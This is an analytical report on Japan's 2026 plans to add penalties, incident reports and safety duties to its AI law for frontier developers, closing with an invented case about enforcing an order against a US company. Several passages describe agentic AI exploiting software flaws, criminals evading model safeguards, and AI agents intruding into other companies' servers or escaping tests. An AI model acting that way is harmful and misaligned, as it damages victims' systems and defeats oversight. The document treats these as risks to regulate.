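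The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) sets out the steps of the attack that officials feared. It would use agentic AI, which makes a plan, carries it out, checks the result and revises the plan. Such a system could find a weakness in an organisation's software, work out how to exploit it, launch the attack and change its approach if the first attempt failed. Unlike a simple attack program, which stops when it meets a defence its author did not expect, an agent can look for another way in. One person could also run many agents at once.

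The same skills are useful for defence, so the plan urges organisations to use such models on their own systems. The June draft recommended "high-performance AI". The final July text changed this to "highly capable frontier AI", which points more clearly to the leading developers, most of them American.

Access to these models thus became a security question for Japan. Reuters reported on 13 May 2026, citing one source, that Japan's megabanks, its largest banking groups, would gain access to Mythos in about two weeks. This suggests that cooperation with Anthropic was working in at least one important sector. But the banks needed Anthropic's consent, and the AI Promotion Act gave the government no power to demand access for anyone. The November proposals cover safety measures, reports and orders, but would not oblige a company to offer its model in Japan.

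Using a model also gives an organisation only part of the information a government would want. A bank can learn how well Mythos finds flaws in the bank's own software, but not whether criminals have got past the model's safeguards or what Anthropic found in its internal tests before release. Anthropic has that information and decides what to publish.

Anthropic publishes some information about misuse of Claude, though no Japanese law requires it to. In September 2026 it described cases of misuse it had cut off, including intrusions by Russian intelligence into more than 20 organisations, according to a headline in 日本時事新聞. Such reports help defenders in any country, but the company chooses when to publish them, and that may be too late for officials dealing with an ongoing attack.

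### The plans of June and July 2026

The government first responded to this problem in the June draft, which announced a policy of working more closely with foreign government agencies and AI developers on risks such as misuse, according to Jiji Press. The draft's opening chapters discussed running the AI Promotion Act smoothly and making it effective, while paying attention to countries that were ahead in using AI, but did not propose penalties.

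Officials called their approach "responsible agile governance". It combined rules under the AI Promotion Act, technical controls built into AI systems, and clearer responsibility inside the organisations that use those systems. The rules and technical controls mattered most for foreign developers, and both still depended on the developers' willingness to cooperate.

The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained on 23 June that the consultation on the draft lasted less than a week and asked for about a month in future. It said the government had handled the December guidelines similarly. A voluntary system depends on companies accepting the rules, so rushing the consultation was a poor way to build support, though officials may have felt they had little choice because of the technology.

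The Cabinet adopted the final plan on 14 July, with changes by the Cabinet Office that bear on Japan's dependence on American developers. The June draft had listed computing power, data platforms and applications among the areas where Japan should become more autonomous in government, defence and critical infrastructure. In the July text, the Cabinet Office added AI models to this list. It also set the goal of securing the autonomy of the whole supply chain, "from minerals to software". The plan contains no explanation for the additions, but they fit the worry that a country can own its data centres and still depend on foreign models.

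Both versions mention cases from the previous six months that may have infringed portrait rights and copyright, without naming Grok or any other product. The July plan added the unauthorised use of voice recordings to its list of recent harms.

Both texts also said that the government would review its systems, including those under the AI Promotion Act. One Asia Lawyers pointed to the final plan's promise of an active and constant review and concluded that the existing law was transitional. However, a review could have led to changes such as better guidelines, more staff or new legislation. In May, a chapter heading in the white paper by the ruling LDP (自民党) had described a move from the strength of regulation to the design of trust, which left room for binding rules without promising them.

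### A code on training data, still without penalties

In August 2026 the government returned to the subject of the Sora 2 dispute when an expert panel largely approved a draft code on generative AI and intellectual property. The code, which is not binding, was to cover overseas companies that offer services for Japan. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* reported that the government planned to finalise it soon.

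The draft asks AI companies to publish an overview of the programs they use to collect data from the internet, and to avoid collecting from pirate sites. It also asks them to tell people, under certain conditions, whether particular works are in their training data. For example, a manga publisher preparing a lawsuit over an AI-generated picture it found online that closely resembles one of its characters could ask the developer whether the original manga was in the training data. People who generate works with AI could ask similar questions, for instance to find out whether they risk copying someone.

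This addresses CODA's complaint about training more directly than the government's October 2025 request did. But the code works on a "comply or explain" basis, so a developer can decline to follow a rule if it gives its reasons, and there is no penalty for refusing. Under the draft, nobody will seek compulsory disclosure of trade secrets or security information. Developers may well regard the contents of their training data as a trade secret, so this exception could cover the most important questions.

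When an earlier version of the code was out for comment in January, the Japan Association of New Economy said it was unclear what would count as an adequate explanation. It asked for examples of good practice and for the article of the AI Promotion Act on which the code was based. The federation had reason to ask about explanations, because "comply or explain" comes from corporate governance, where investors who dislike a company's explanation can sell their shares. A manga publisher can't put that pressure on OpenAI. It can publicise a bad explanation or use it in a lawsuit, but the code does not help it get a better one.

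The code is also evidence that the government still had some confidence in voluntary rules. It kept using them for copyright in August 2026, and the November draft on penalties leaves copyright to existing laws and guidelines.

### The decision to review the law

Plans for penalties became public on 22 October 2026. The government was considering fines for AI businesses that neglected measures against cyberattacks or ignored official investigations and orders, according to the South Korean news site iNews24, which cited the Yomiuri newspaper. The reason given was criticism that the present law is ineffective because it has no penalties.

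On the same day, a new council on AI and digital reform held its first meeting at the prime minister's office. The review of the AI law was one of its five topics. Most of the others concerned removing obstacles to AI. They included the rules that reserve certain work for lawyers and other licensed professionals, and the status of contracts made by AI agents. 日本時事新聞 reported that the council was also asking companies, until 30 October, which regulations hindered them. The council intended to work out stronger AI governance only after the new year.

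On 26 October, the government's expert panel on AI strategy discussed the plan for a working group on the AI law and how AI might change public services and industry by 2030, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). Only 8.9% of businesses in medicine, care and welfare had adopted or were using generative AI. The government thus had to make its rules stricter for a few powerful models without discouraging the many organisations that had barely begun to use AI.

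Two days later the group met for the first time. Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, told it that the government would review the whole body of law on AI, including the AI Promotion Act. He said it was no longer enough to argue about whether to tighten or loosen regulation. According to the document setting up the group, the main reason for the review was growing concern that people might misuse high-performance AI or that it might behave unexpectedly, either of which could gravely endanger citizens' lives. On 9 November, Prime Minister Takaichi repeated the commitment at an international conference on AI security, 日本時事新聞 reported.

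The working group's November draft gave two further reasons: the EU and California already imposed duties on AI developers, and the investigation under Article 16 had met with some refusals. One view at the first meeting was that Article 16 was written for cases where rights have already been infringed. If a developer discovered that its new model could shut down a power grid, officials would want to know before anyone tried it, but it was doubtful that Article 16 gave them sufficient grounds to ask.

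The cases of the previous year support some of these reasons better than others. OpenAI and xAI both announced changes within about two weeks of the first harm, so the cases do not show that foreign developers simply ignored Japan's concerns. In both cases, however, the harm was visible and many others were complaining too. Companies seem to have been less forthcoming when Japanese officials wanted information. X had not answered by mid-January, and some businesses did not help with the Article 16 investigation. The evidence is limited, and much of it lacks names and dates, but it supports a power to demand reports more than it supports broad new rules on how AI products behave.

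Neither Sora 2 nor Grok would clearly fall under the powers that the working group later proposed, which focus on cyberattacks, CBRNE terrorism and comparable disruption. No published case from this period shows a frontier developer withholding information from Japan about a cyberattack. The argument for compulsion in that field therefore rests largely on what could happen if officials had to rely on developers' goodwill during an emergency. The government's AI strategy panel did not wait for such a case and outlined a bill on 27 November, thirty days after the working group first met.

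## The draft of November 2026, provision by provision

The outline of 27 November followed the working group's first debate on 28 October, a draft by its secretariat on 11 November and the summary draft of 18 November. Each step made the plan more specific, but none produced the text of a bill, so every duty and power described here is still a proposal.

### The working group and its first debate

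The working group is part of the government's expert panel on AI strategy. Jōji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the group, according to 日本時事新聞. Three other members, Ikegai, Tonomura and the lawyer Atsushi Okada, helped write the 2024 plan for binding rules. The remaining three are Naoaki Okazaki of the Institute of Science Tokyo, Miho Naganuma of the business federation Keidanren, and Yōsuke Okada, who runs the AI company ABEJA.

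Like Ikegai, Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, Naganuma sat on one of the advisory panels behind the 2025 law, according to 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). So more than half of the working group's members are revising a law they helped prepare. Unlike the 2025 study group, the working group has no member from a national association of consumer advisers. It also has no member from a foreign developer.

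The opinions in the minutes of 28 October differ considerably. One was that industry-specific laws apply close to the point where someone uses AI, so no law covers the stage when a developer builds and experiments with a model. In 2024, 殿村 and colleagues had similarly asked whether frontier models needed their own law in addition to the industry laws. Another opinion was that AI law should not try to address every risk, since personal data rules and industry laws could handle many of them.

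Members also worried that companies unsure whether the law covers them might drop useful projects to be safe, and that a law Japan could not enforce abroad would put most of the burden on domestic businesses.

The discussion touched on two stronger tools: an emergency order for cases that threaten citizens' safety, and a direct penalty, which punishes a company for unsafe conduct even if no official has told it to stop. The group rejected direct penalties three weeks later, and its list of proposed powers contains no emergency order.

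Members also asked how to handle open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, when nobody knows who developed them. The later drafts do not seem to contain an answer.

### High-performance AI and a short list of risks

On 11 November the secretariat drew on the debate to classify AI by performance and type of risk. It saw a strong need for binding law in only one of the four resulting combinations.

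| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a certain level of performance | Binding law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

The new law would cover an advanced model that helps someone attack a power grid. If the same model invented a scandal about a politician, ordinary defamation law would apply instead. A weak chatbot that repeats hacking advice from an old textbook would also fall outside the new law, because its performance would be too low.

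The specified risks named in the summary draft of 18 November are the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, CBRNE terrorism and the like, and unexpected behaviour by the AI itself, where these could seriously disrupt society. The group would legislate only in fields where existing law cannot deal with an "unknown risk", or where harm on an unprecedented scale has become a concrete danger. 日本時事新聞 reported that the group considered a single law for all AI risks inappropriate.

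Misuse and unexpected behaviour call for different safeguards. A person who misuses a model has to ask it for something, so the developer can train the model to refuse and can watch for suspicious requests. When an AI agent misbehaves without a malicious user, there may be no request to refuse, so the developer has to restrict which systems the agent can reach and be able to stop it.

Guidelines would continue to cover much of what the law leaves out. The communications and economy ministries are revising their guidelines for AI businesses and plan to publish an updated version in March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026). An expert panel began the work on 30 October and is considering safeguards for AI agents and robots, such as giving an agent as few permissions as possible and stopping it when something goes wrong. The bill also covers unexpected behaviour, so a large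 provider may face both binding and non-binding provisions on the same subject.

### Providers before users

The secretariat also distinguished AI service providers from users. It gave providers priority because existing laws, including industry-specific ones, do not cover them. Criminal and industry laws already cover much of what users do. For example, breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime with or without a chatbot's help.

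The bill outline keeps this choice. The new penalties would not apply to users, according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026).

Deciding who counts as a provider is harder. According to IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), Kyodo had pointed out after the hearing of 11 November that AI companies increasingly divide the work, with some doing basic research, others building the underlying models and others serving the public. The secretariat left open how the law should treat each of these stages.

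A week later the group settled on "AI service providers", meaning those who provide information-processing services that use AI. This definition fits ChatGPT and Claude well, but is a poorer fit for a model that a developer is still testing and has not offered to anyone. If such a model broke out of a test and damaged a Japanese company's systems, the developer could argue that it was not yet providing a service. The lack of rules for development and experiment, which members had noticed on 28 October, might therefore remain at least partly unresolved.

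Open-weight models raise a similar difficulty. A developer that only publishes a model's weights might not count as providing a service, while a small Japanese company that runs the model for its customers would. The duty could then fall on the company that knows less about how the model works.

### Performance and use in Japan

The law would apply only to providers that meet two conditions. The first is that the provider's AI must perform well enough to play a central role in causing serious harm. The group would consider excluding services that are low-risk by design, for instance because they serve one narrow purpose. A system that only reads X-rays could do so very well and still be useless to someone planning a cyberattack.

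The second condition is use in Japan. The group reasoned that a domestic law should cover only AI services that could do serious harm in Japan, and that a business must be able to recognise that it has a legal duty. It therefore thought it sensible to consider how much people in Japan use the service. The group wrote that foreign services used there "to a certain extent" should be covered as a matter of course.

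Kyodo's report on the bill outline refers to providers with a certain number of users in Japan. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, adds that the government would designate providers based on their number of users and the performance of their products. He names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as companies that would be covered if enough people in Japan used their services. Designation would address the concern raised on 28 October about companies that cannot tell whether they are covered, because the government would tell them. The platform and smartphone laws already use designation.

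The number of users is a poor measure of danger, though. One skilled criminal with a powerful model may be enough for a serious attack, so a model with only a few hundred Japanese users could still help someone abroad break into a Japanese hospital. A model with ten million Japanese users could be harmless. Counting users makes more sense as a way to connect a company with Japan and give it fair warning. If the government sets the number high, some dangerous services will remain outside the law.

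### Companies that build on another company's model

Many Japanese companies offer services that run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A software company in Osaka, for example, might sell hospitals a program that summarises patients' records and sends each request to an American model. The summary draft calls it reasonable for the upstream provider, in this case the American developer, to take the safety measures. The group advised caution about imposing the same duties on a company that only builds a model into its product, when the law already ensures that model's safety, because that could hold back innovation.

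This makes practical sense because the developer trained the model and can change what it refuses to do, while the Osaka company mostly controls only what its own program sends and displays. It also puts more of the law's burden on American companies.

But the group did not promise a complete exemption. Its reasoning depends on the upstream model already being subject to the law. If a Japanese company uses a model that falls below the threshold of use in Japan, or an open-weight model without a known developer, there may be no upstream provider with a legal duty. The case for lighter treatment would also be weaker if a company retrained a model and reduced its safeguards in the process, because it would no longer be merely building someone else's product into its own.

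### How the provisions changed

On 11 November, the secretariat listed four items for the law. A week later, the group split reporting into two duties and added a larger role for Japan AISI. Press reports on the bill outline give more detail, though some give more than others.

| Provision | Secretariat's draft, 11 November | Summary draft, 18 November | Press reports on the bill outline, 27 November |
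|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Duty for providers, against specified risks | Duty for providers | Duty to prevent cyberattacks, refuse dangerous requests and stop AI from intruding into other companies' servers |
| Reports | To the state, so that it can collect information on risks | Reports of serious harm; compulsory reports when the state asks | Reports of serious incidents; penalty for false reports (Faisal) |
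| Recommendation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order | Yes, with a penalty for breach | Yes, with a penalty for breach | Yes, with a penalty for breach |
| Japan AISI | Role under discussion | Larger role, not yet defined | Technical assessments (Faisal) |
| Inspection, public naming, designation, checks on users | Not listed | Not listed | Yes (Faisal) |

### Safety measures

The first duty applies before anything goes wrong. Kyodo's report gives two examples. A provider would have to make its AI refuse questions that could help terrorists, such as how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It would also have to prevent the AI from overstepping its limits, for example by intruding unexpectedly into another company's servers.

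Refusals are difficult to get right in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. An engineer checking whether a bank's software has a certain weakness may need the model to try to exploit it. A model that refused every such request would be less useful to criminals, but also to Japanese banks and infrastructure companies, and the government wants them to use frontier AI for defence.

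According to Faisal, providers of AI with offensive cyber abilities would have to verify their users and refuse requests that amount to cyberattacks. A provider could then let a known security company do things that it denies to an anonymous customer. It is unclear how much proof of identity the law would require, and strict checks could burden small defenders without stopping a criminal using a stolen account.

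The examples also leave open how good the safeguards must be. Developers cannot guarantee that a model will refuse every dangerous request, because users keep finding new ways to phrase them. One person getting past the safeguards should not by itself prove a breach, but officials will need a standard for deciding when a provider has done too little.

### Reports to the government

The summary draft would require providers to report serious harm on their own initiative and, separately, to answer the state's demands for information. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* confirms that the bill outline requires operators to report serious incidents. Faisal adds that the most serious threats would be escalated to the prime minister.

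If criminals used a chatbot to break into a hospital, the developer would have to tell the government once it learned that its model had contributed to serious harm. Officials could then demand to know how the criminals got past the safeguards and whether others could do the same.

The group's summary draft describes the first duty as a report on the *occurrence* of serious harm. It also calls it indispensable for the government to collect information quickly when such harm may be about to happen. Together, these passages suggest that a developer that finds a dangerous flaw before anyone has exploited it might not have to report it. Officials could demand the information, but only if they already had some reason to ask. The Cabinet Office could close this gap by making developers report serious near misses as well, though this would lead to more reports and more arguments about what counts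 as a near miss.

The group also considered the burden on companies. It wants Japan's rules to fit with those of other countries, since global companies already have to comply with foreign laws, and it wants to avoid duplicating reports that other Japanese laws require. Officials would have to take trade secrets into account, because much of the technology behind advanced models is secret. Companies asked for some of the same things at the hearing of 11 November.

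A provider could still disagree with officials about what the officials need to see. A report on how a safeguard failed may also show how to defeat it, so the government would have to keep the reports secure. The proposals mention handling sensitive information with care but set out no rules for storing or sharing it.

### Japan AISI and inspections

The Cabinet Office would need technical experts to interpret these reports, and it could draw on Japan AISI, which is part of a public agency for information technology. The government had been discussing how to strengthen the institute well before the working group existed, and the Cabinet Office lists three meetings on the subject in February and March 2026.

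The summary draft proposes a larger role for Japan AISI but does not define that role. According to Faisal, the institute would assess how capable an AI is and whether its safeguards are adequate, both of which are hard to judge technically. The capability assessment would help decide whether a provider is covered, and the safeguard assessment would help decide whether it deserves a recommendation.

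Both judgements require access to more than the public version of a model. The reported provisions do not require developers to show Japan AISI their internal tests, their records of misuse or a version of the model without safeguards. The institute might get these by agreement, as it would have to now, or the government might try to get the same information through compulsory reports.

Toshiharu Furukawa, the digital minister, who also oversees AI strategy, said on 10 November that Japan would use the institute's knowledge to work more closely with other countries on risk assessment and information sharing. Japan could avoid some duplicate testing by using foreign assessments, if the developer and the other government agreed to share them.

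Faisal also reports that officials could carry out on-site inspections at companies with inadequate safeguards. Inspections let officials check a company's answers against its documents and systems. But most of an American developer's documents, systems and staff are outside Japan, where Japanese officials normally cannot inspect without consent.

### Recommendation, order and penalty

Kyodo, Jiji Press and Faisal all report that inadequate safeguards would lead to the usual Japanese steps of a recommendation, then an order, and a penalty only for disobeying the order.

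The summary draft was less clear on this point. Its list of provisions mentions penalties for breaching an order or a duty to report, but in explaining the principle, the group wrote that penalties should apply when a business does not comply with a *recommendation* or a demand for a report. Under that wording, a company might have committed an offence merely by ignoring a recommendation. Reports on the bill outline suggest that the drafters chose the usual sequence.

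The penalty for failing to report also needs clarification. The summary draft's list could cover both a company that refuses to answer a demand from the authorities and one that breaks the statute by not reporting an incident officials do not yet know about. However, the draft's explanation of indirect penalties seems to cover only the refusal. If the bill does not punish unreported incidents, a developer could withhold a report unless officials ask for it.

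According to Faisal, the government could also publish the names of companies that fail to follow a recommendation or an order. This would put some pressure on a provider even before the government issued an order. Large AI developers sell to banks, hospitals and governments, which may care more about such an announcement than individual chatbot users would.

### Why the drafters chose indirect penalties

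The working group held that Japan should not regulate the development or use of AI itself, and it saw no need to change the national policy of promoting research and use to strengthen competitiveness. But it also concluded that the state must be able to collect information and that this power needs a penalty behind it. Under an indirect penalty, companies may still build and sell advanced AI without a licence, but they must respond to the state's lawful demands for information or face punishment.

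Orders also have a legal advantage. The advisory panels of 2025 had noted that a rule restricting people's rights must be precise, and it would be hard to define in a statute exactly how well a model must resist misuse, because the methods of attack change every few months. An order can require one company to fix a particular weakness by a particular date, and it is fairly easy to check whether the company has obeyed. The statute still needs to define the provider's general duty, but misunderstanding a vague phrase in that definition does not carry a prison sentence.

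The approach also makes companies less likely to hide problems. If inadequate safeguards were themselves an offence, a developer that reported an incident might be providing evidence against itself. The group did not give this reason in the published account, but it is a practical benefit for a law that depends so heavily on information.

The drawback is weaker deterrence. A provider could neglect its safeguards, wait for a recommendation, fix the fault and face no penalty under this law, even if people had already been hurt. Victims might still sue. A company that expects officials to find few of its faults has a reason to spend less on preventing them.

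A more serious difficulty is that the procedure may be too slow. A recommendation followed by an order can work for an incomplete disclosure, like those the communications ministry handled under the platform law in 2026, when the deadlines ran for months. But an AI-enabled cyberattack may do its damage in hours. The participants in the October debate who raised emergency orders and direct penalties presumably had such cases in mind. Unless the bill lets officials skip or shorten the recommendation, they may be unable to use its strongest power in time for the emergencies that justify the law.

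### The fine and the prison term

The penalties are the best-known details of the bill outline, but also the least certain. Faisal, writing on the technology site Paktechstan, says a business that disobeys an order could face a fine of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), and individuals could go to prison for up to a year. He credits The Japan Times with the point that the drafters had ChatGPT and Claude in mind, but gives no source for either penalty.

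Jiji Press and a Kyodo report relayed by IT之家 both confirm that the outline contains a safety duty, incident reports, recommendations, orders and penalties. Neither gives the size of the penalties or mentions prison, inspections or public naming. Kyodo's mention of a minimum number of users matches Faisal's account of the scope, but only Faisal describes a formal designation. His account of user verification also goes beyond Kyodo's examples.

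The figures are still plausible because they match the maximum penalties for disobeying an order under the personal information law, which the drafters may have used as a model. The reported amounts will remain unconfirmed until the government publishes the bill.

A fine of this size would matter less to a large developer than the publicity around it. The prison term could worry individuals more, but Faisal does not explain who in a company it would apply to. Under the principle of indirect penalties, it should apply to those responsible for disobeying the state or lying to it, not to engineers who made a mistake.

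### The European and Californian thresholds

The secretariat gave the working group a comparison with the EU's AI Act and the laws of California and other American states. The EU and state laws both use computing power as a first test, measured by the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. That number is a rough guide to how capable the model is likely to be.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. The state laws set the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would fall under the stricter European rules but not the state laws.

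| | Japan, as proposed | EU | California and other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | Ability to play a central role in serious harm; no number yet | 10^25 operations (presumption of systemic risk) | 10^26 operations |
| What can lead to a fine | Disobeying a demand for a report or an order | Breach of the rules | Breach of the rules |
| Maximum fine | ¥100 million, as reported by Faisal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million |

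With a compute threshold, a developer knows roughly where it stands before training begins. Japan could also adopt an existing figure, so companies would not need a new calculation. But one view at the meeting of 28 October was that the law should also classify models by measuring what they can do, because the computing power needed would fall. As training methods improve, a developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold would miss models as dangerous as those it once covered.

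Measuring ability directly would fit the summary draft's wording better than measuring compute, because the draft's criterion is whether an AI could play a central role in serious harm. Japan AISI could, for example, test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in realistic software. But such tests are slower, and the result may depend on how skilfully the testers use the model. A developer might not know whether the law applied until the tests were over. The government could combine the two methods, using a compute figure to choose which models to test and the test results to decide whether the law applies.

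The fines differ far more than the thresholds. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, a European fine of 3% would be €300 million, several hundred times the maximum reported for Japan. The reported Japanese fine is also lower than California's. Japan could fine a company only after it ignored a demand or an order, whereas Europe and California can fine it for the breach itself.

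The EU's heaviest fines are higher still, at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to 欧州連合日本政府代表部's *EU AI規則の概要* (2024), a summary by Japan's mission to the EU. Those amounts apply to banned uses of AI, not to the ordinary duties of model developers, so the 3% figure is the proper comparison. The EU law also covers companies outside the EU that provide AI systems there, according to the same summary. It would therefore not be unusual for Japan to include foreign providers, but the maximum fines they faced would be unusually low.

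A low fine may be deliberate if the main aim is to get information. A company that already has to prepare incident reports for other authorities would save little by refusing to send similar ones to Japan. The fine would have less effect if Japan asked for something no other government had requested, or ordered an expensive change to a model.

### What is still undecided

The summary draft did not specify the penalties, the performance threshold or the date on which the government would submit the bill. Kyodo reported after 27 November that detailed criteria would follow later. The main open questions are:

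- how the government will measure performance, and where it will draw the line
- how many users in Japan amount to use "to a certain extent"
- what counts as a serious incident, how quickly a provider must report it, and whether near misses count
- whether the law reaches models that a developer is testing but has not released
- who has the safety duty for an open-weight model without a known developer
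- how far companies that build on or retrain another company's model are exempt
- what Japan AISI may demand to see
- whether officials can issue an order at once in an emergency
- whether the reported fine and prison term will appear in the bill

The timetable is also uncertain. In November the government planned to present its overall reform by the end of 2026, according to Kyodo's report on the second meeting. Jiji Press gave no date for submitting the bill, but Faisal expects the government to submit it during the 2027 ordinary session, which typically opens in mid-January. Even the bill might not settle all of these questions, because Japanese statutes often leave numerical thresholds and reporting procedures to later Cabinet or ministerial orders.

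## Whether the draft could bind a developer based in the United States

If the Diet passes the bill roughly as the press has described it, the law will bind OpenAI or Anthropic only if it covers a company in California that serves people in Japan and Japanese officials have some way to act if the company refuses to comply. International law gives Japan wide freedom over what its law covers, but Japan's power to enforce that law mostly stops at its own borders.

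### Covering a company and enforcing the law against it

The standard case on both points is the *Lotus* judgment, which the Permanent Court of International Justice issued in 1927. The French steamer *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish ship the year before, killing eight people, and sailed on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. The court rejected France's objection and held that Turkey could apply its criminal law to the officer because his conduct had taken effect on a Turkish ship. But it also held that, unless some rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Turkey could try the officer because he had come to Constantinople, but if the *Lotus* had sailed home, Turkish police could not have gone to France to arrest him.

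The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Fourth, The Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (2018), a standard reference for American judges, accepts that a state may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect on its territory. Japan's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in December 2017 when it upheld a surcharge on a Malaysian subsidiary of Samsung SDI for fixing the price of television tubes. The companies had made their agreement outside Japan, but the court found that they had distorted a market that included Japan.

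An AI service used in Japan has a more obvious connection to the country than that cartel did, because its developer deals with people there and usually charges them. Japan's personal information law already relies on this connection. South Korea's AI law, in force since 22 January 2026, covers any conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. According to the Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, a foreign company that offers a Korean-language service or earns money from Korean users cannot avoid that law just because it has no server or office in Korea.

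The working group's test, use in Japan "to a certain extent", is narrower than international law requires. A model with no Japanese users could still help someone attack a Japanese power company, and the attack's effect in Japan would probably justify applying Japanese law to the model's developer.

Enforcement is more restricted. The *Restatement* follows the *Lotus* rule that a state needs another state's consent to enforce its law there. Without US consent, Japanese officials therefore cannot search an office, seize a server or arrest an engineer in the United States. A clause requiring foreign providers to obey the law would not by itself give officials any new power there. After the 11 November meeting, 日本時事新聞 listed how to make overseas businesses comply among the issues still to be discussed.

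### An invented case: an attack on a Japanese bank

Northgate is a hypothetical developer in San Francisco that sells access to its AI model directly to customers around the world. Its subsidiary, Northgate Japan, has forty employees in Tokyo who find customers and help them use the product. In this example, the revised law is in force and the government has designated Northgate as a provider.

One Friday night, intruders break into a regional bank in Nagoya, copy customer records and stop all transfers for two days. Investigators find that scripts on a computer the intruders used sent thousands of requests to Northgate's model, which runs in a data centre in Oregon. On Monday the Cabinet Office demands a report on which accounts sent the requests, how they got past the model's safeguards, whether other accounts have used the same method and what Northgate has done to stop it.

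The demand should go to the American parent, because the parent provides the service. If officials sent it only to Northgate Japan, the subsidiary could truthfully reply that it just sells the product and does not have the records. The government could avoid this argument by designating both companies, as it did with Apple under the smartphone law.

It could also require a domestic representative, though press reports on the bill outline do not mention one. Korea's AI law requires large foreign AI companies to name one if they have no address or office in Korea. 이 explains that the representative submits the results of certain safety measures to the government and helps keep documents accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law while carrying out these duties, the breach counts as the developer's own. A similar Japanese clause would make it harder for a parent company to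 blame a local office that knows little. In the invented case, Northgate has at least registered in Japan as a foreign company, so officials can probably deliver the demand to its registered representative in Tokyo within a day.

**Who holds the information.** The account records and the intruders' requests are on the parent's servers, and the engineers who understand the safeguards work in San Francisco. Northgate Japan has contracts, invoices and customers' support questions, but it may have nothing about the intruders, who could have opened their accounts from any country. The bank has logs of activity on its own network, and its regulator can demand them. Officials in Tokyo can use those logs to reconstruct much of the break-in without Northgate, but not to learn how the model contributed to it.

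Even if Northgate wanted to cooperate, American law might stop it from handing over the intruders' conversations with the model. The Stored Communications Act limits when companies that carry or store messages for the public can disclose the contents of those messages, and it has no general exception for foreign governments. Whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled. Northgate could still explain how its safeguards failed.

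Japanese police could ask the American authorities to obtain the conversations themselves under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty, in force since 2006. Breaking into a bank's computers is a crime in both countries, so the request would have a reasonable chance, but such requests are usually slow. The treaty is also meant for criminal cases, so it would help the police identify the intruders more than it would help the Cabinet Office find out whether Northgate's safeguards were good enough.

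Inspectors at Northgate Japan's Tokyo office might find messages in which headquarters told staff there about the attack. Those messages could show when the company learned of the attack, and so whether it reported it too late. The inspectors would not find the model or the records of its use there.

An employee's laptop might, however, give inspectors access to a database on an American server. In a criminal case in February 2021, Japan's Supreme Court held that investigators may copy data from a server abroad without asking the other government if the server is in a country that has joined the Convention on Cybercrime, as the United States has, and a person with lawful authority to disclose the data consents voluntarily. A sales manager in Tokyo whose head office has refused to cooperate is unlikely to have that authority. The ruling also concerned police work, so it may not apply in the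 same way to an inspection by the Cabinet Office.

If the parent company, Northgate, refuses to submit a compulsory report, the refusal itself should be punishable under the working group's principle of indirect penalties. Officials could also recommend better safeguards, publish Northgate's name if it ignores the recommendation, and issue an order. All of these steps are paperwork, so officials can complete them without Northgate's help once they have a way to deliver the documents.

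If Northgate disobeys the order, the Cabinet Office can refer the case to prosecutors. Criminal procedure has stricter rules on delivery than administrative procedure. Under Japan's Code of Criminal Procedure, a court cannot serve an indictment by posting a public notice, and the indictment lapses if the accused does not receive a copy within two months. A developer with no one in Japan might therefore avoid trial for disobeying a valid order. Northgate is unlikely to avoid trial this way because it has a representative in Tokyo.

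A court could then fine the parent. Prosecutors could collect the money from whatever Northgate owns in Japan, such as a bank account, its shares in Northgate Japan or the payments Japanese customers owe it. These assets would easily cover a fine of 100 million yen, the reported maximum.

If Northgate had no assets in Japan, prosecutors would need an American court to collect a fine. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines, a rule set out in the *Restatement*. California, where many frontier developers are based, expressly excludes fines and other penalties from its statute on foreign money judgments.

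In the best-known example involving a technology company, a French court ordered Yahoo in 2000 to keep users in France away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia or pay 100,000 francs a day. According to the lead opinion of a US federal appeals court in *Yahoo! v. LICRA* (2006), it was very unlikely that any American court would enforce such a penalty. Yahoo had changed its auction rules by then, though it denied doing so because of the French order.

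The reported prison term of up to a year would be a greater risk for staff in Japan than for those in the United States. Japanese police could arrest the head of Northgate Japan for signing a report knowing it to be false. If the chief executive decided in California to ignore an order, prosecutors would first have to show that the offence applies to a decision made abroad, because Japanese criminal law mainly covers acts in Japan. The bill would need to settle whether the offence applies to such decisions.

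Extradition is not a realistic way to enforce the draft against a developer in the United States. The treaty that Japan and the United States signed in 1978 requires an offence punishable by more than one year in prison in both countries, so a maximum of one year is just too short. A longer term would not help either, because US federal law has no obvious equivalent to the crime of disobeying a Japanese order on AI safety.

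The United States does extradite people to Japan for other crimes. In 2021 it handed over Michael and Peter Taylor, an American father and son who had helped Carlos Ghosn, the former chairman of Nissan, flee Japan while he awaited trial. Their offence carried up to three years in prison, and they had committed it in Japan.

Northgate's executives might have to avoid travelling to Japan, and the company would have a criminal record there. But after many months of proceedings, a conviction and a fine of 100 million yen, the Japanese government might still not know how the intruders got past the safeguards.

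### The fine compared with revenue

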